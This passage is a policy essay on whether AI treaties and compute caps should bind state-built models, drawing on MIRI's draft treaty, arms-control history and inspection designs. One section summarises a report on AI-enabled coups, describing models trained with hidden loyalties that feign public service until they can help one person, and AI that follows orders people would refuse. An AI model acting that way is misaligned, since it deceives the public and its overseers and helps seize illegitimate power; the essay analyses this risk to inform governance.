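Some governments can also get enough chips. The 35,000 chips that the US Commerce Department has allowed HUMAIN to buy could reach even Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP in about 11 months, if each sustained 10^15 operations a second and HUMAIN used them for nothing else. Training a useful model at that scale would also require skilled staff and a great deal of data. HUMAIN may not have these yet, since it bought its largest model from MiniMax.

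State-trained models lag behind the frontier, which is a good reason not to burden small ones now. That lag doesn't justify a permanent exemption, and a rule is easier to agree on before a government has built a model the rule would forbid.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler who controls powerful AI might no longer need the cooperation of many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines this danger. Leaders have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to seize power or hold it illegally, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems could do these people's work, their refusal would matter much less.

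Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A government could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader and follow orders that a person would refuse. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would appear to serve the public until it had a chance to help the person it was loyal to. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities such as designing weapons, planning operations and hacking, and use them before anyone else could respond.

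A government that trains its own model decides what the model refuses, and has no supplier that can object, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. If the model is secret, outsiders can't check it for hidden loyalties. And if a cap on AI development applied to companies but not the state, the law would give the government sole access to models above the cap.

This argument concerns future models. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI on this scale, and a model that translates cantonal documents or drafts letters in Polish can't replace an army. The argument also applies to companies, since Forethought's report warns about company executives as well as heads of state. It supports a limit on anyone, including a government, who could gain sole control of a model capable of enabling a coup.

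MIRI's critics argue the opposite, that the treaty itself would encourage authoritarian rule. Its inspectors would monitor computing centres and track AI researchers, and a government could misuse the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think unrestricted development is more dangerous, because one to ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, shared international control and more openness as safeguards. These would help, but they would be least reliable in countries whose courts can't restrain the police.

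### The case for public AI

Supporters of "public AI" see state models as a remedy for concentrated power. They want governments, universities and non-profits to build AI that anyone can use and the public can hold to account, alongside commercial AI. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, called for public investment in open AI in a 2024 paper, *Public AI*. Also in 2024, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that governments relying on a few companies for AI are exposed to those companies' failures and conflicts of interest, and should build some capacity of their own.

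The Swiss model Apertus is probably the best example of a state-trained model. Its developers publish the weights and training data, and a non-profit service called the Public AI Inference Utility lets people outside Switzerland use it. If only a few companies can make good models, those companies decide which requests the models refuse and how much people pay. A public model gives schools and hospitals an alternative.

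OpenAI accepts the concern about concentration, at least in principle. Its *Built for broad benefit* opposes power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and its *Introducing AI Futures* adds that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. These statements are weak evidence of how OpenAI will act, because it benefits from the present concentration. But they do show that neither private nor state ownership resolves the concern.

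A strict cap could make private concentration worse by preserving the leading companies' advantage. MIRI's draft treaty bans new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using older models under supervision. An American company could keep selling a model it trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty, while Swiss universities couldn't train a replacement for Apertus with a tenth of that.

Open weights would partly solve this problem. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A public body could run one and train it further within the lower cap. The body would still depend on whoever had released the model, and would have less and less to offer if companies' older models were much better.

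The case for public AI is therefore a good argument against a very low cap, but a poor one for exempting states from every rule. Apertus is valuable as a public alternative because it is open, and duties to document a model and respect copyright don't threaten that. A model that a government keeps on its own servers doesn't spread power, because it only adds to the closed models companies already have, and its owner also controls the police.

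### Whether states would sign

Governments rarely accept outside limits on things they consider vital to their security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in continued development, but many governments share this fear. A treaty binding states may therefore never get enough signatures, and a rule for companies alone seems more likely to be adopted.

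The history of arms control offers some encouragement that treaties can bind states. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the MIRI draft, notes that governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. Nuclear treaties therefore had to bind states. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 led the United States and Russia to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

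Arms treaties have also failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. The United States withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in the world. States sign limits when their rivals accept them too and when they can check on each other, and their commitments are much less reliable without those checks.

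For the same reason, leaving states out would probably make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI development by their companies but not by their militaries. Each would suspect the other of moving its best researchers into a military laboratory, and each would have a reason to do it first. Scher and colleagues make assurance against secret projects a central aim of their draft because neither side trusts the other. An agreement that exempted military laboratories, where a secret project is most likely, would not provide that assurance.

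A treaty could also offer its members easier access to AI chips in return. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also identifies the specialised supply of chips as a major source of leverage, though it is less optimistic about restraint between countries than about rules within one. For Saudi Arabia or South Korea, a reliable supply of chips might be worth some inspections. The offer would mean less to China, which is building its own supply.

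Smaller agreements are more likely for now. Amodei wants American legislation and cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomes a US plan for a hotline between the two countries on AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit training, but it could make later limits easier to negotiate, because governments that report accidents to each other have already acknowledged that they run AI systems that can fail.

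### Three ways to include states

Legislators and diplomats could treat state developers in three ways:

| Design | What a state developer would owe | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | The same limits, tests and documents as a company | Models that a public body publishes or uses in public services |
| Separate regime with inspection | The same limits, with inspectors who check compliance in confidence | Secret models trained with very large amounts of computing |
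| Exemption with disclosure | No limits, only a declaration of its models and computing | First steps between governments that don't trust each other |

The simplest rule to write gives states and companies the same duties, and the EU's AI Act already comes close to this for models that a public body releases. Users get the same protection whoever trained the model, and a company can't escape a rule by handing the work to a ministry. Equal duties are weakest for secret work, because an intelligence agency required to publish a summary of its training data would get an exemption or ignore the law. A fine may also fail to deter a public body, and a foreign state can claim immunity for some of its property.

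Inspection is easier to reconcile with secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, provided it gives inspectors another way to verify compliance. Under MIRI's draft, computing centres that matter to national security could similarly have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors.

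Some checks on training reveal almost nothing about what a model has learned. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate the most training they could have done. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With today's methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a ministry with slow connections could use its models but not train large ones.

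A lower cap requires much more intrusive inspection. At full speed, Isambard-AI could pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, so inspectors would have to watch almost everything the machine did. It would need nearly six years at the same speed to pass Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, so a count of the chips and an occasional visit might be enough. A government that would never accept the closer supervision might accept the visits. The higher cap allows riskier models, but it may protect people better if states will let others verify it and would refuse a stricter one.

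Few governments would want American and Chinese inspectors to decide whether their universities may train a model. An international agency with staff from many countries would be easier to accept, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has been, though probably slower. The United States and China, however, may trust only their own inspections of each other.

Exempting state models on the condition that governments disclose them is the design governments would most readily sign, but also the one they could most easily abuse. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1987 to send each other annual declarations about relevant laboratories. For decades, fewer than half sent one in a typical year, and nobody could check those that arrived. A government that wanted to hide a large model would leave it out of its disclosures.

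Declarations can still be a useful beginning. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with openness and measures to build trust. If governments declared the date and site of every training run above 10^26 FLOP, other countries could compare the declarations with satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. A government that made a false declaration would then run some risk of being caught. Governments would also learn what inspectors needed to see before having to negotiate inspections.

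The three designs can work together. Equal duties suit PLLuM, Apertus and Falcon, whose developers publish their models for others to use and have little to keep secret. A separate inspected regime would suit a security service or state company that trained a secret model near the frontier. Moving to the inspected regime should depend on the computing power used and the model's abilities. If a government could choose that regime merely by calling a model secret, it would have a reason to make more of its models secret.
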